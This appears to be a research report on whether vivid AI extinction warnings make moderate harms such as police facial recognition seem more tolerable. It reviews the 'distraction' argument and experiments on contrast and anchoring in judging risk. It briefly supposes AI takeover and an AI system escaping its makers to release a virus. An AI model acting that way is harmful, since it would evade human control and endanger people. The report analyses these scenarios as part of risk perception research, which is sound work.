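# Whether vivid catastrophe scenarios make moderate AI harms seem tolerable

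## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Critics have repeatedly argued that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are themselves harmful. Police surveillance and the manipulation of voters seem minor next to extinction, they say, so people tolerate harms they would otherwise have fought. This objection combines a psychological claim about how people judge one danger in the presence of another with a political claim about what they then let companies and governments do.

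The argument became prominent in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Much of the debate since then has centred on the phrase "existential risk". Some philosophers use it broadly, to cover extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that in arguments about AI it mostly means extinction.

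In this report, a catastrophe scenario is a description of AI causing human extinction, mass death or a sudden takeover. A moderate harm is an AI harm short of catastrophe, such as surveillance or manipulation. "Moderate" is relative to catastrophe, and such a harm can still be serious for the person affected, such as someone the police wrongly arrest. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles, is hard to classify. It could count as moderate because nothing dramatic happens on any given day, or as catastrophic because of its eventual outcome.

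### The claim in one case

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On 9 September the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, recounts the episode and the alarm that followed.

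Suppose a Londoner reads all this at breakfast and that evening a pollster calls to ask about face recognition in the street. London police mount cameras on lampposts, staff monitor them remotely, and officers on the ground stop people whose faces match a watchlist, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). During a six-month pilot in the borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. Local councils have begun using similar technology. North Tyneside and Preston each operate more than 100 cameras with face recognition, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026).

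If the critics are right, the Londoner will judge the cameras more leniently than if she had not read the article that morning. Nobody can observe that difference in one person, because she cannot both read the article and not read it. Researchers therefore use a between-subjects experiment, in which they show each group a different message and compare the groups' answers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have done this with messages about AI.

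### What the critics say

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, asking people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial says that doomsday talk spurs nations to race for AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens calls to regulate them. It also says that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The same year, Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. Their list of real threats opens with wrongful arrests and a growing surveillance dragnet, and they accuse corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". More recently, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting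 with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

The argument returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI down. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, takes up a suggestion by the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe that extinction claims may create a smokescreen for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child abuse images among these dangers, and thinks all three need urgent legislation. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), argues that people fixated on a future catastrophe are forgetting the harm AI already does, though he does not ask anyone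 to stop worrying about superintelligence. In one of his examples, a chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military mobilised to board the ship before officials caught the error. Marcetic adds that a war between the two countries could go nuclear, so his example involves both a present harm and a possible catastrophe.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading. The timing may bear on their motives, but it is weak evidence about the effects of their warnings, because extinction warnings had by then been in the news for three years and the opposition had still grown.

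Most of these writers say that regulators and the public are paying attention to the wrong risks. This is the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk from AI lowers concern about its present harms. They do not quite say that someone who has just read about extinction will find face recognition less bad. An older column by the philosopher Peter Singer, republished by Common Dreams (2021), comes closer to that claim. Singer credits Phil Torres with the observation that a focus on existential risk can shrink current problems "to almost nothing" while providing a rationale for nearly any step that improves the odds of survival. But Singer was worried about people who hold longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and newspaper readers may not react the same way.

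People do make such comparisons in public. In 2023 Hinton said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru, a researcher, after a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that those harms are existential for the people who suffer them. Hinton had ranked two dangers by size but had not said that the smaller one was acceptable. Much of the dispute depends on whether audiences draw that conclusion.

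Swoboda and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to set out and test the distraction argument. They reconstruct it as a claim that extinction talk raises hype and investment, gives executives control of the policy debate, lets corporations frame discussion around the future, and draws politicians towards laws about AI that does not yet exist. For each effect they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would crowd out work on present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, since the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They grant that some trade-offs exist, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023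 for a pause in AI development, and the political examples stop in 2024. A larger limitation here is that all four effects concern institutions, so the argument could be wrong about parliaments and still be right about individuals, such as the Londoner on the telephone.

### Price's reply

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the figure nearer one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident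 in ten million flights, as a very crude ceiling on acceptable risk. Even at that rate, multiplying the risk by eight billion people gives 800 expected deaths.

Under the rule, those who want to set an extinction risk aside must meet the higher standard of proof, because wrongly dismissing such a risk does far more harm than wrongly investigating one. The obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by alleging a large enough disaster. Price concedes that the rule has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. He and the critics disagree about the facts here. Hubinger's 10 per cent looks made up to Ball, and if all such estimates are made up, Price's reply is much weaker.

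Price also asks why people should not care about short-term and long-term risks together, given that good regulation has to deal with both. That is advice about what deserves attention, while the critics' claim, in the form that matters here, is about how paying attention to extinction affects people's judgement. Both sides could be right, because extinction might merit serious thought and thinking about it might still make a camera on a lamppost seem trivial.

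### The claim as five premises

For catastrophe scenarios to make moderate harms tolerable by comparison, five things have to be true:

1. People meet the catastrophe scenario.
2. When they come to consider a moderate harm, they judge it against that scenario.
3. The moderate harm then looks less severe to them.
4. Because it looks less severe, they find it more acceptable.
5. The effect lasts long enough to matter politically.

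Any step in this chain can fail. A reader may dismiss extinction as science fiction and compare the cameras with burglary, or with the ordinary CCTV she already knows. The extinction scenario may also make the cameras seem worse. Psychologists call it a contrast effect when the judgement of one thing shifts away from something more extreme seen with it, and an assimilation effect when the judgement shifts towards the extreme. In a case of assimilation, a Londoner frightened about AI in general by the morning's news may find the cameras more sinister than before. Or she may rate them as less severe but oppose them just as firmly. She may also give a lenient answer that evening and forget the article by the weekend, though a steady run of headlines could renew the effect.

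The claim requires all five premises to be true, so each must be very likely for the claim to be likely. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole claim about 17 per cent.

### Severity, likelihood, concern and tolerance

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, and likelihood is how probable it is. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines risk as the two taken together and notes that everyday speech blurs them. Someone who watches a steeplechaser approach a high fence and says "that's risky" may mean that a fall would be nasty, without having a view on whether the horse will fall. The distinction matters when comparing hazards as different as extinction and face recognition. Extinction is as severe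 as an outcome can be, and people disagree wildly about its likelihood. Face recognition is already in use, and the severity of its effects ranges from almost nothing for most passers-by to wrongful arrest for a few. A pollster who asks how big a risk each one is will get answers that mix severity and likelihood in unknown proportions.

Concern is how worried a person says they are about a harm. Tolerance is willingness to accept a harmful practice, or to forgo a remedy for it. People who are more concerned are often less tolerant, but not always. For example, a commuter who walks past the Croydon cameras late in 2026 might be very concerned about them because she has read that police arrested an innocent man after a false match, and because she worries about racial bias. She might still accept the cameras because one arrest in the pilot sent a registered sex offender to prison for two years,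 and because the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised safeguards and an independent watchdog in November.

Philosophers would call hers a textbook case of toleration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, toleration in the strict sense requires an objection to a practice and reasons for accepting it that outweigh the objection without removing it. A commuter who has no objection to the cameras is indifferent, and one who objects but feels powerless is enduring them. The Health and Safety Executive draws a similar line. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and still want it reduced. They find a risk acceptable when they will take it more or less as it is. A survey that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would record all these people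 the same way.

### Four routes to acceptance

Talk of catastrophe could make people more tolerant of moderate AI harms by weakening their objections, strengthening their reasons to accept the harms, or keeping them from weighing the matter at all. Each process affects people's answers differently.

| Route | What happens | Severity rating of the moderate harm | Concern about it | Acceptance of it |
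|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The harm looks smaller beside the catastrophe | Falls | Falls | Rises, if acceptance follows perceived severity |
| Displacement | The harm gets less attention | Unchanged | Falls, most clearly when people choose or rank their worries | Little change in stated views; less pressure for a remedy |
| Justification | People accept the harm as the price of safety | Unchanged | Unchanged, and possibly high | Rises, but only for practices that promise protection from the catastrophe |
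| Habituation | People grow used to the harm | Drifts down over months or years | Drifts down | Drifts up |

The five premises describe only contrast. Justification does not require a lower severity rating. The Croydon commuter would accept more cameras if she believed they would help stop an AI-assisted attack, even if she thought just as badly of them as before. Displacement does not require people to compare the two hazards. It is hard to detect with a direct question, because asking about face recognition draws attention to it. Asking people to name their own worries is a better test.

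Habituation differs from the rest in its cause. People object less to the cameras because they have lived with them, which could happen even in a town where nobody had heard of AI extinction. If concern about face recognition falls over five years while warnings of catastrophe multiply, the warnings may not have contributed to the fall. Assimilation would produce the opposite pattern to contrast. After a catastrophe message, severity ratings and concern would rise, and acceptance would fall if it changed at all.

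## When a worse hazard makes another look smaller, and when it makes it look bigger

The critics' claim depends on contrast, but anchoring, one of the best-known findings in the psychology of judgement, would have the opposite effect. People who consider a high number before making an estimate usually estimate higher than people who start from a low number. If anchoring applied to AI harms, a reader who had been thinking about eight billion deaths would overestimate the damage that street cameras do, whereas contrast would lead the same reader to underestimate it.

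A worse hazard can make another look smaller, through contrast, or bigger, through anchoring. Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, illustrate contrast with a passenger who steps off a hot, stuffy bus and briefly finds a warm day cool. They also describe an anchoring experiment by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler about the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. Some participants first said whether the gate was wider or narrower than a given width, and others whether it was taller or shorter than a given height. Everyone then estimated either its width or its height. The estimates moved towards the given figure, and they moved further when both questions were about the same dimension.

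Anyone who says that extinction warnings make other harms seem smaller therefore has to explain why extinction would work like the hot bus rather than the number.

### What decides the direction

One explanation of contrast is the standard-of-comparison account, which holds that people judge something using only part of what they know, along with whatever is in front of them. An extreme example differs noticeably from the thing they are judging, so they use it as the standard, and noticing the difference pushes their judgement away from it. Someone who has just looked at photographs of a house fire will mostly notice how a damp cellar differs from a fire, so the damp will seem less serious.

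Strack and Mussweiler's selective-accessibility account attributes anchoring to the facts people have just recalled. When people are asked whether a gate is wider than some figure, they recall facts that bear on its width, and those facts are still fresh when they estimate the width a minute later. The same facts have little bearing on its height, so anchoring is weaker when people are asked about width and then estimate height. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2021), in *Context dependency in risky decision making*, describe how Mussweiler extended this account to explain why judgements sometimes move towards a comparison and sometimes away from it. People first form a quick overall impression of whether two things are alike. If they seem alike, people look for further similarities, and the judgement moves towards the comparison. If they seem unlike, people look for differences, and it moves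 away.

Contrast may also arise when people notice that an example is influencing their judgment and try to correct for it. A reader who thought the morning's headlines had made her jumpy might discount her own unease about the cameras.

On all these accounts, it matters whether the two things seem to be of the same kind. Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad (2002), in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, suggest that contrast is likely when the comparison is a specific example, clearly separate from what people are judging, extreme enough to notice, and relevant to the judgement. The rate of a disease among men meets all these conditions when someone is judging the rate among women. The share of men who play a musical instrument does not, and the researchers guess that it would produce little or no contrast. So for contrast, the two things must be similar enough to compare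 but different enough to tell apart. A vague idea, such as "this sort of thing is rare", is more likely to pull the judgement towards it.

How far apart the options are also matters. In *The Contrast and Assimilation Effects in Decisions Under Risk*, Heilprin and Erev (2024) produced both contrast and assimilation with a single gamble. Online participants chose repeatedly between a sure zero and an even chance of winning or losing 10, with other choices mixed in. Contrast appeared when the other gambles were clearly better or worse. People took the even gamble 53 per cent of the time when the others had a 60 per cent chance of winning, and 80 per cent of the time when the others had a 40 per cent chance.

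In a second study, the other gambles had the same average value as the safe option beside them, but they involved only gains for one group and only losses for the other. The gains group mostly chose the safe option in those choices and took the even gamble 44 per cent of the time. The losses group gambled more and took it 77 per cent of the time. This is assimilation, because people treated the even gamble more like the choices around it. Heilprin and Erev propose that a clear difference in the feature people care about most, in this case the average value of taking the risk, produces contrast, and that without such a difference people carry their habits over from one choice to the next.

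The third condition is that people judge both things on the same dimension. The Brandenburg Gate experiment shows this for anchoring, and Brewer and Chapman later tested it for contrast.

### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci turned contrast into arithmetic in the 1960s. Under his range-frequency theory, people judge an item by its position among all the items they have in mind, and they measure that position in two ways. They look at how far along the range it lies, from the mildest item to the most severe, and at how many of the other items it outranks. The formula is:

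J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's place in the range, which is its distance from the mildest item divided by the distance between the mildest and the most severe. F is its rank, which is the fraction of the other items that are milder. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts compared with F.

Suppose someone has five AI harms in mind, with severities of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and gives range and rank equal weight, so that w = 0.5. The harm of severity 4 is three units above the mildest, and the full range is five units, so R is 0.6. It is more severe than two of the other four harms, so F is 0.5. Its score is the average of R and F, which is 0.55.

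Adding two catastrophes, with severities of 20 and 30, widens the range from 5 units to 29, so R falls to 3/29, or about 0.10. The harm still outranks two others, but there are now six others, so F falls to 0.33. The score drops to about 0.22, so the harm looks less than half as bad as before, even though its severity hasn't changed.

Varying the example shows where the drop comes from.

| Severities in mind | R | F | Score of the harm of severity 4 |
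|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus 30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus 20 and 30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus 20 and 300 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus 1.5, 2.5, 3, 20 and 30 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The first catastrophe causes most of the drop in the harm's score. Adding a second barely changes the harm's rank, and making the worst one ten times worse doesn't change it at all, so either lowers the score only a little further. If people judge this way, the critics have less reason to worry about increasingly lurid scenarios than about the first one. Thinking of several petty harms as well brings the score partway back up.

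Adding catastrophes of severity 20 and 30 to the list lowers the score of the worst ordinary harm the most. That harm, with a severity of 6, falls from 1.00 to about 0.42, while the mildest harm scores zero in both lists. The order of the five original harms doesn't change, so a survey in which people only ranked them would miss the effect.

The severities and the weight in this example are invented. The theory also leaves open the most important question, which is whether people put the catastrophe in the same set as the harm they are judging. Experiments have to establish when they do. If they do not, the score stays at 0.55. The formula can never produce assimilation, because adding a worse item either lowers the score of a lesser one or leaves it at zero.

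### Disease rates and risk ladders

People who learn that 12 per cent of women get a certain disease may not know whether to find that alarming. Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad thought people would decide by comparing it with the rate among men, even though that rate has no bearing on a woman's chances. They gave 188 students descriptions of invented diseases, including "stomach churn discomfort", which affected 12 per cent of women in every version. One group read that it affected 4 per cent of men, and the other read 20 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated women's vulnerability to it at 4.08 on average, and the second at 3.43.

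The students also diagnosed a woman called Anna, who had either stomach churn discomfort or an equally likely disease that affected 12 per cent of women. Among students who had read that stomach churn discomfort was rare in men and the other disease common in men, 71 per cent chose stomach churn discomfort. Among those who had read the reverse, 44 per cent did. Faulty memory does not explain much of this, because for three of the four diseases the researchers tested, the effect on vulnerability ratings also appeared among students who remembered the correct figure.

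In a later experiment with 91 students, Windschitl and colleagues tested a case where the contrast with men's risk pointed to the wrong answer. One disease affected 11 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men, and another affected 12 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. Asked which disease women were more vulnerable to, the students tended to choose the first, although it was slightly rarer among women. Students told to take their time and recall the figures made the same mistake. Because the students compared the two diseases directly, the result is hard to attribute to differences in how people use a rating scale, a problem that affects many other findings of contrast.

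Some students avoided this mistake in a last experiment, in which all 81 first learned the figures almost by heart. Those who then thought carefully about their answers correctly picked the 12 per cent disease. Those who went with their gut feeling still leaned towards the rarer disease, although the difference was statistically reliable in only one of the two pairs of diseases. People can evidently know the right number and still have an impression that contradicts it. Which of the two they act on depends on how well they know the number and how hard they think, and few members of the public know figures about AI harms as well as these students knew theirs.

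Windschitl and his co-authors suspect that something similar happens with heart disease. It is the leading cause of death among women in Western countries, yet people often underrate the danger to women. Before age 65, men are about three times as likely to have it, and that comparison may be part of the reason, though its effect is hard to separate from other influences on how doctors and patients think about women's health.

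A risk ladder is another way of putting worse cases next to the one that matters. It is a chart that lists levels of exposure to a hazard, with the lowest at the bottom and the risk from each level printed beside it. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine that a test had found a particular level of radon or asbestos in their homes, then gave them a brochure containing such a ladder. The same level appeared a quarter of the way up the ladder for some homeowners and three-quarters of the way up for others. The risk was identical, but in both experiments homeowners who found themselves higher on the ladder felt more threatened. What they intended to do about the contamination differed significantly in only one experiment.

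Baker (1995), in *How Location and an Action Standard on a Risk Ladder Affect Perceived Risk*, repeated the test with 78 US Air Force employees and an invented hazard called fibronite. Baker added up their answers about likelihood, seriousness, concern and fear to give a threat score between 4 and 23. The score averaged 15.36 for people whose level was high on the ladder and 12.87 for people whose level was low. Some ladders also had a line marking the level at which people should take action. People whose level was below the line averaged 12.77, while people whose ladder had no line averaged 15.81. So an action threshold can also serve as a comparison that makes a hazard seem less threatening.

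In the range-frequency model, moving up the ladder raises R from 0.25 to 0.75 if people judge the scale by height on the page. But they may assume that a higher position on the page means a higher risk, without thinking about the worse levels above. The ladder experiments are consistent with contrast, but they are weaker evidence for it than the disease experiments.

### Taking the risk

In the disease and ladder experiments, people mostly gave ratings. Park and colleagues wanted to see what people did, so they had students play a computer game in which a figure walks along a path that keeps dividing. One branch runs behind a protective wall and earns nothing. The other offers a coin but no protection from a device that may explode and cost the player points. The devices come in two colours. One colour, the focal hazard, exploded 33 per cent of the time for everyone. The other, the context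 hazard, exploded 20 per cent of the time for one group of players and 46.7 per cent for the second group.

Players met one device at a time and could see its type, so the other type didn't change the odds they faced. It still affected their choices. In the first study, with 303 students, players took the exposed branch past the 33 per cent device about 59 per cent of the time when the other device was safer, and about 67 per cent when it was more dangerous. In the second study, with 585 students and collapsing towers instead of exploding devices, the figures were about 51 and 56 per cent.

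The researchers report the size of these effects as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's choices associated with one factor, setting aside variation associated with the others. The context hazard had an effect size of 0.06 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, while the value of the coin had effect sizes of 0.24 and 0.34. What people stood to gain from a risk therefore mattered far more than which other risk they had in mind. If the same is true of face recognition, whether people think it catches criminals will matter much more than whether they have been reading about extinction.

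The effect also faded in the second study. When players only made choices and did not rate any likelihoods, contrast was clear in stretches of the game that came at the start and absent in those that came at the end. Park and colleagues are not sure why, but they mention that experiencing a hazard, with its actual costs and rewards, may help people ignore irrelevant comparisons.

The contrast effect was about as strong for players who read the explosion rates as for players who learned them by watching 50 demonstrations, so a written description can be enough to produce it. Range-frequency theory had predicted this. Some rival accounts had predicted a weaker contrast among people who learn by watching, because they may not notice at first that the hazards differ, or may mix up which one exploded. Contrast appeared in the second study, where players rated the chance of an explosion using phrases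 from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", but the researchers found no significant contrast in the first, where players gave percentages. Players giving percentages may have worked from the rates they had read or seen, while those choosing phrases may have reported their impressions. Most polls about AI use words, as the second study did. The timing of the questions also differed between the studies, so the answer format may not explain the different results.

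### How easily contrast disappears

Brewer and Chapman set out to find the limits of the effect. Each of their students first rated a set of hazards that were extreme in how likely they were or in how much people can control them. For example, a student might rate the chance of everyday mishaps such as sneezing twice in one day. The researchers call these extreme hazards anchors, even though they were looking for contrast. The student then rated eight middling hazards, including catching flu and spraining an ankle.

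The researchers varied how many anchors there were (two or eight), whether they were high or low, and whether students rated the anchors and the middling hazards on the same dimension or switched between likelihood and controllability. Contrast appeared only when students rated eight anchors and kept to the same dimension throughout. In that condition, students who had rated high anchors rated the first middling hazard about 0.7 of a standard deviation lower than students who had rated low ones. Across the whole sample of 291, the effect was small, with a correlation of 0.18, or about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. The contrast had gone by the second middling hazard, presumably because the first had become the new point of comparison.

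Each of the eight conditions had only about 36 students, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, as Brewer and Chapman acknowledge for the conditions in which the dimension changed. The figure of eight also seems unlikely to be a general rule, since Windschitl and colleagues got contrast from a single percentage, and Park and colleagues from a single device. The difference may be that students who read "4% of men, 12% of women" can hardly avoid comparing the two, but have little reason to compare a sneeze with a sprained ankle. Brewer and Chapman also note that earlier researchers had produced contrast with one anchor by setting it in a richly descriptive story, which is the form AI catastrophe scenarios often take.

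### More dangerous than what?

These four studies compare a high context with a low one, such as 20 per cent of men with 4 per cent, or a device that explodes 46.7 per cent of the time with one that explodes 20 per cent of the time. They do not compare a high context with no context. The difference they found therefore does not show whether the worse hazard makes the focal one look smaller, which the critics' argument requires, or the milder hazard makes it look bigger, or both.

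Heilprin and Erev did include a control condition, and its result is awkward for the critics. People in that condition took the even gamble 78 per cent of the time. Surrounding it with better bets cut the figure to 53 per cent, but surrounding it with worse ones raised it only to 80, so nearly all the contrast came from the better bets. Perhaps the control figure was already too high to rise much, but the result is still a reason not to assume that contrast is equally strong in both directions.

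The best evidence that a worse hazard can lower concern about another comes from research on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes and can cause lung cancer. Gold, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *The unintended impact of smoking-risk information on concerns about radon*, showed non-smokers messages about radon, some of which also mentioned that smoking causes lung cancer. In a first trial, with 462 non-smokers, those who read about smoking were less concerned about radon. A second trial, with 583, compared a message that left smoking out, one that described it as a cause of lung cancer, and one that added that smoking and radon are especially dangerous together. Both messages about smoking reduced concern about radon, but only the one about the combined danger reduced intentions to test the home for it.

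Non-smokers who read that radon is especially dangerous to smokers had a good reason to worry less, since they learned that their own risk was lower than a smoker's. The message that only described smoking as a cause of lung cancer gave non-smokers no such reason, but their concern about radon still fell. This is close to what the critics allege about AI, that describing a greater danger makes people worry less about a lesser one. However, smoking and radon both cause lung cancer, so they are more alike than extinction and surveillance are.

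### What this suggests about extinction and surveillance

These experiments studied hazards such as invented diseases, household gases, sprained ankles and exploding devices in a game, so anything they imply about AI is an inference. The inference is worth making because contrast occurs under fairly specific conditions, and we can ask how well extinction and surveillance meet them.

Extinction scenarios easily meet one condition for making face recognition look less harmful by contrast, because extinction is extreme and nobody would confuse it with face recognition. If people do place both in the same set, range-frequency theory implies that they will judge face recognition cameras to be much less harmful.

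It is much less clear that people would compare police face recognition with extinction. Extinction is a single event that would happen to everyone, while police surveillance is already happening and affects some people more than others. Ordinary CCTV is a closer comparison for the cameras. Extinction and face recognition share the label "AI", but how much that label matters probably depends on who is asking and how. A pollster who introduces the cameras as "another risk from AI" encourages people to compare them with extinction in a way that a pollster asking about policing does not.

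The label could also produce assimilation, making a moderate harm look worse. A detailed scenario in which a particular system escapes its makers and releases a virus is the sort of distinct example that encourages contrast. But many readers will remember something vaguer from a week of headlines, such as "AI is dangerous and nobody is in control of it". Vague ideas tend to shift people's next judgements towards them, including judgements about cameras. Experiments on moral condemnation give another reason to take this possibility seriously, because they show that exposure to a grave wrong can make people judge a lesser one more harshly.

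The need for a shared dimension is a bigger problem for the critics. When Brewer and Chapman's students judged successive hazards on different dimensions, the contrast disappeared. People thinking about extinction are likely to ask how probable it is and whether anyone would survive. When they think about face recognition, they are more likely to ask whether it is accurate, whether it treats black and white people alike, and whether they trust the police with it. People rarely judge extinction and surveillance on the same dimension unless a questionnaire supplies one, for example by asking how worried they are about each item on a list.

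Another difficulty is that the critics' argument is about severity, but none of the four main studies set a mild outcome beside a terrible one. They varied how likely a hazard was, how easily people could control it, or where its level stood on a chart. Most people would judge a wrongful arrest more likely than extinction, since police have already arrested people after false matches and extinction is, at most, a possibility. Comparing the two on likelihood would therefore make a wrongful arrest look more probable by contrast. In answers that mix severity with likelihood, the two contrasts could partly cancel out.

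Judging by the experiments, any effect would probably last minutes rather than months. In Brewer and Chapman's study a single intervening item removed the contrast, and in Park and colleagues' second study it wore off over the course of a game. Someone who passes the Croydon cameras every day can also judge them by her own experience, which may protect her from irrelevant comparisons. But repeated headlines could renew the effect. Brewer and Chapman suspect that some older experiments found a lasting contrast because they kept repeating the extreme examples.

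Contrast is therefore most likely when a survey asks about surveillance immediately after mentioning extinction and has people rate the severity of both on the same verbal scale. It is much less likely when someone reads about the end of the world in the morning and answers a question about policing that evening.

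## Whether a lower rating means greater tolerance

Suppose a survey finds contrast, with people who have just rated human extinction giving police face recognition 4 out of 10 for severity and people who have rated nothing else giving it 6. The first group may think just as badly of the cameras as the second, and may have given a lower number only to keep the top of the scale for extinction. The critics would instead conclude that thinking about extinction had made the cameras seem less bad. Even if the critics are right, the first group may still want the police to take the cameras down.

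### What a 4 out of 10 means

People decide for themselves what deserves a 10 on a rating scale, and an extreme example can change that decision without changing their other views. Brewer and Chapman think this happened in a 1978 experiment by Marsh and Parducci, in which participants rated the morality of various acts from "very, very bad" to "very, very good". Everyone rated the same 27 acts, mixed with 29 others that were much worse in some participants' lists than in others. Participants whose lists included the much worse acts gave the shared acts better ratings. On Brewer and Chapman's explanation, the most extreme act takes up one end of the scale and pushes the ratings of the other acts towards the opposite end.

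In *Effects of rank ordering stimuli on magnitude ratings*, 203 students ranked six environmental issues by importance and then rated them. Those who ranked from the most important down gave more extreme ratings than those who ranked from the least important up, rating the issues as both more important and more trivial. The issues can hardly have become both, so the students must have been using the numbers differently.

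The table below shows how this could mislead a pollster if each person gives a 10 to the worst thing they have in mind. It uses invented units for each person's private sense of how bad things are.

| | Burglary | Face recognition | Worst thing in mind | Rating of face recognition | Face recognition compared with burglary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading about extinction | 15 | 30 | 50 | 6 | 2 times as bad |
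| After, if only the scale has stretched | 15 | 30 | 75 | 4 | 2 times as bad |
| After, if face recognition seems less bad | 15 | 20 | 50 | 4 | 1.3 times as bad |
| After, if all ordinary harms seem less bad | 10 | 20 | 50 | 4 | 2 times as bad |

The rating drops from 6 to 4 in all three cases, but only the last two involve a change of view. A pollster who sees only the ratings cannot tell which case has occurred.

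### A cruel prank and a war crime

In *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, Chituc, Crockett and Scholl (2026) ran nine experiments with ordinary labelled scales and got people to rate a humiliating prank as immoral as, or more immoral than, an internationally recognised war crime involving murder. Presumably nobody believed the prank was really that bad. A dog can be big for a house pet and small for a mammal, and in the same way a prank can be dreadful compared with other pranks but still less immoral than a war crime.

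The absurd result disappeared when the researchers switched to magnitude estimation, a method from the study of the senses. The researcher assigns a number to a benchmark, and people rate everything else in proportion to it. If stealing a bicycle counts as 10, someone who thinks another act is five times as bad gives it 50. Everyone has the same reference point, and the scale has no maximum to reserve for an extreme case.

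Chituc and colleagues also used magnitude estimation to re-examine a recent study of moral luck, the question of whether people should get more blame when their actions happen to turn out badly. They reached essentially the opposite conclusion from the one that labelled scales had supported. The choice of scale also mattered in *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling* (Chituc and Scholl, 2025), which first used labelled scales to reproduce a finding that women experience anger more intensely than men. Over four experiments, the difference reliably disappeared with a scale designed for comparing groups.

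Experiments on AI messages also compare groups. If one group reads about extinction and the other about something less dramatic, the two may use different scales. A difference in their ratings may then mean no more than the difference between the students who ranked from the top and those who ranked from the bottom.

Magnitude estimation would miss the change in the last row of the table, where thinking about extinction has made burglary and face recognition look milder by the same proportion, so that face recognition still seems twice as bad as burglary. The method also assumes that people can put numbers on their own reactions. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* describes this assumption as common to all such direct methods, and lists coarse resolution and random error among the faults of ordinary rating scales.

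Researchers can also avoid the problem by measuring something whose meaning does not depend on the scale, such as how many months in prison people would impose or whether they would support a ban. Park and colleagues recorded whether players in a game took a risk, and still found contrast. Crime researchers have used punishments as the measure.

### Shorter sentences after worse crimes

Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, asked 152 students at the University of the Basque Country to choose prison sentences for five crimes. Each crime had seven options spread across the range that Spanish law allows. The fifth crime was always the same violent robbery, with options from 12 to 36 months. Half the students first chose sentences for four more serious crimes, including negligent homicide and the corruption of minors, while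 the other half first chose sentences for four milder ones, including threats and a road safety offence.

Students who had just sentenced people for graver crimes were more likely to give the robber 12 or 16 months and less likely to give 32 or 36. This is the best support in the crime research for the critics' fourth premise, that people are more lenient about a harm once it looks less severe. Anchoring would have had the opposite effect, because the longer sentences these students had just given would have pulled the robber's sentence up.

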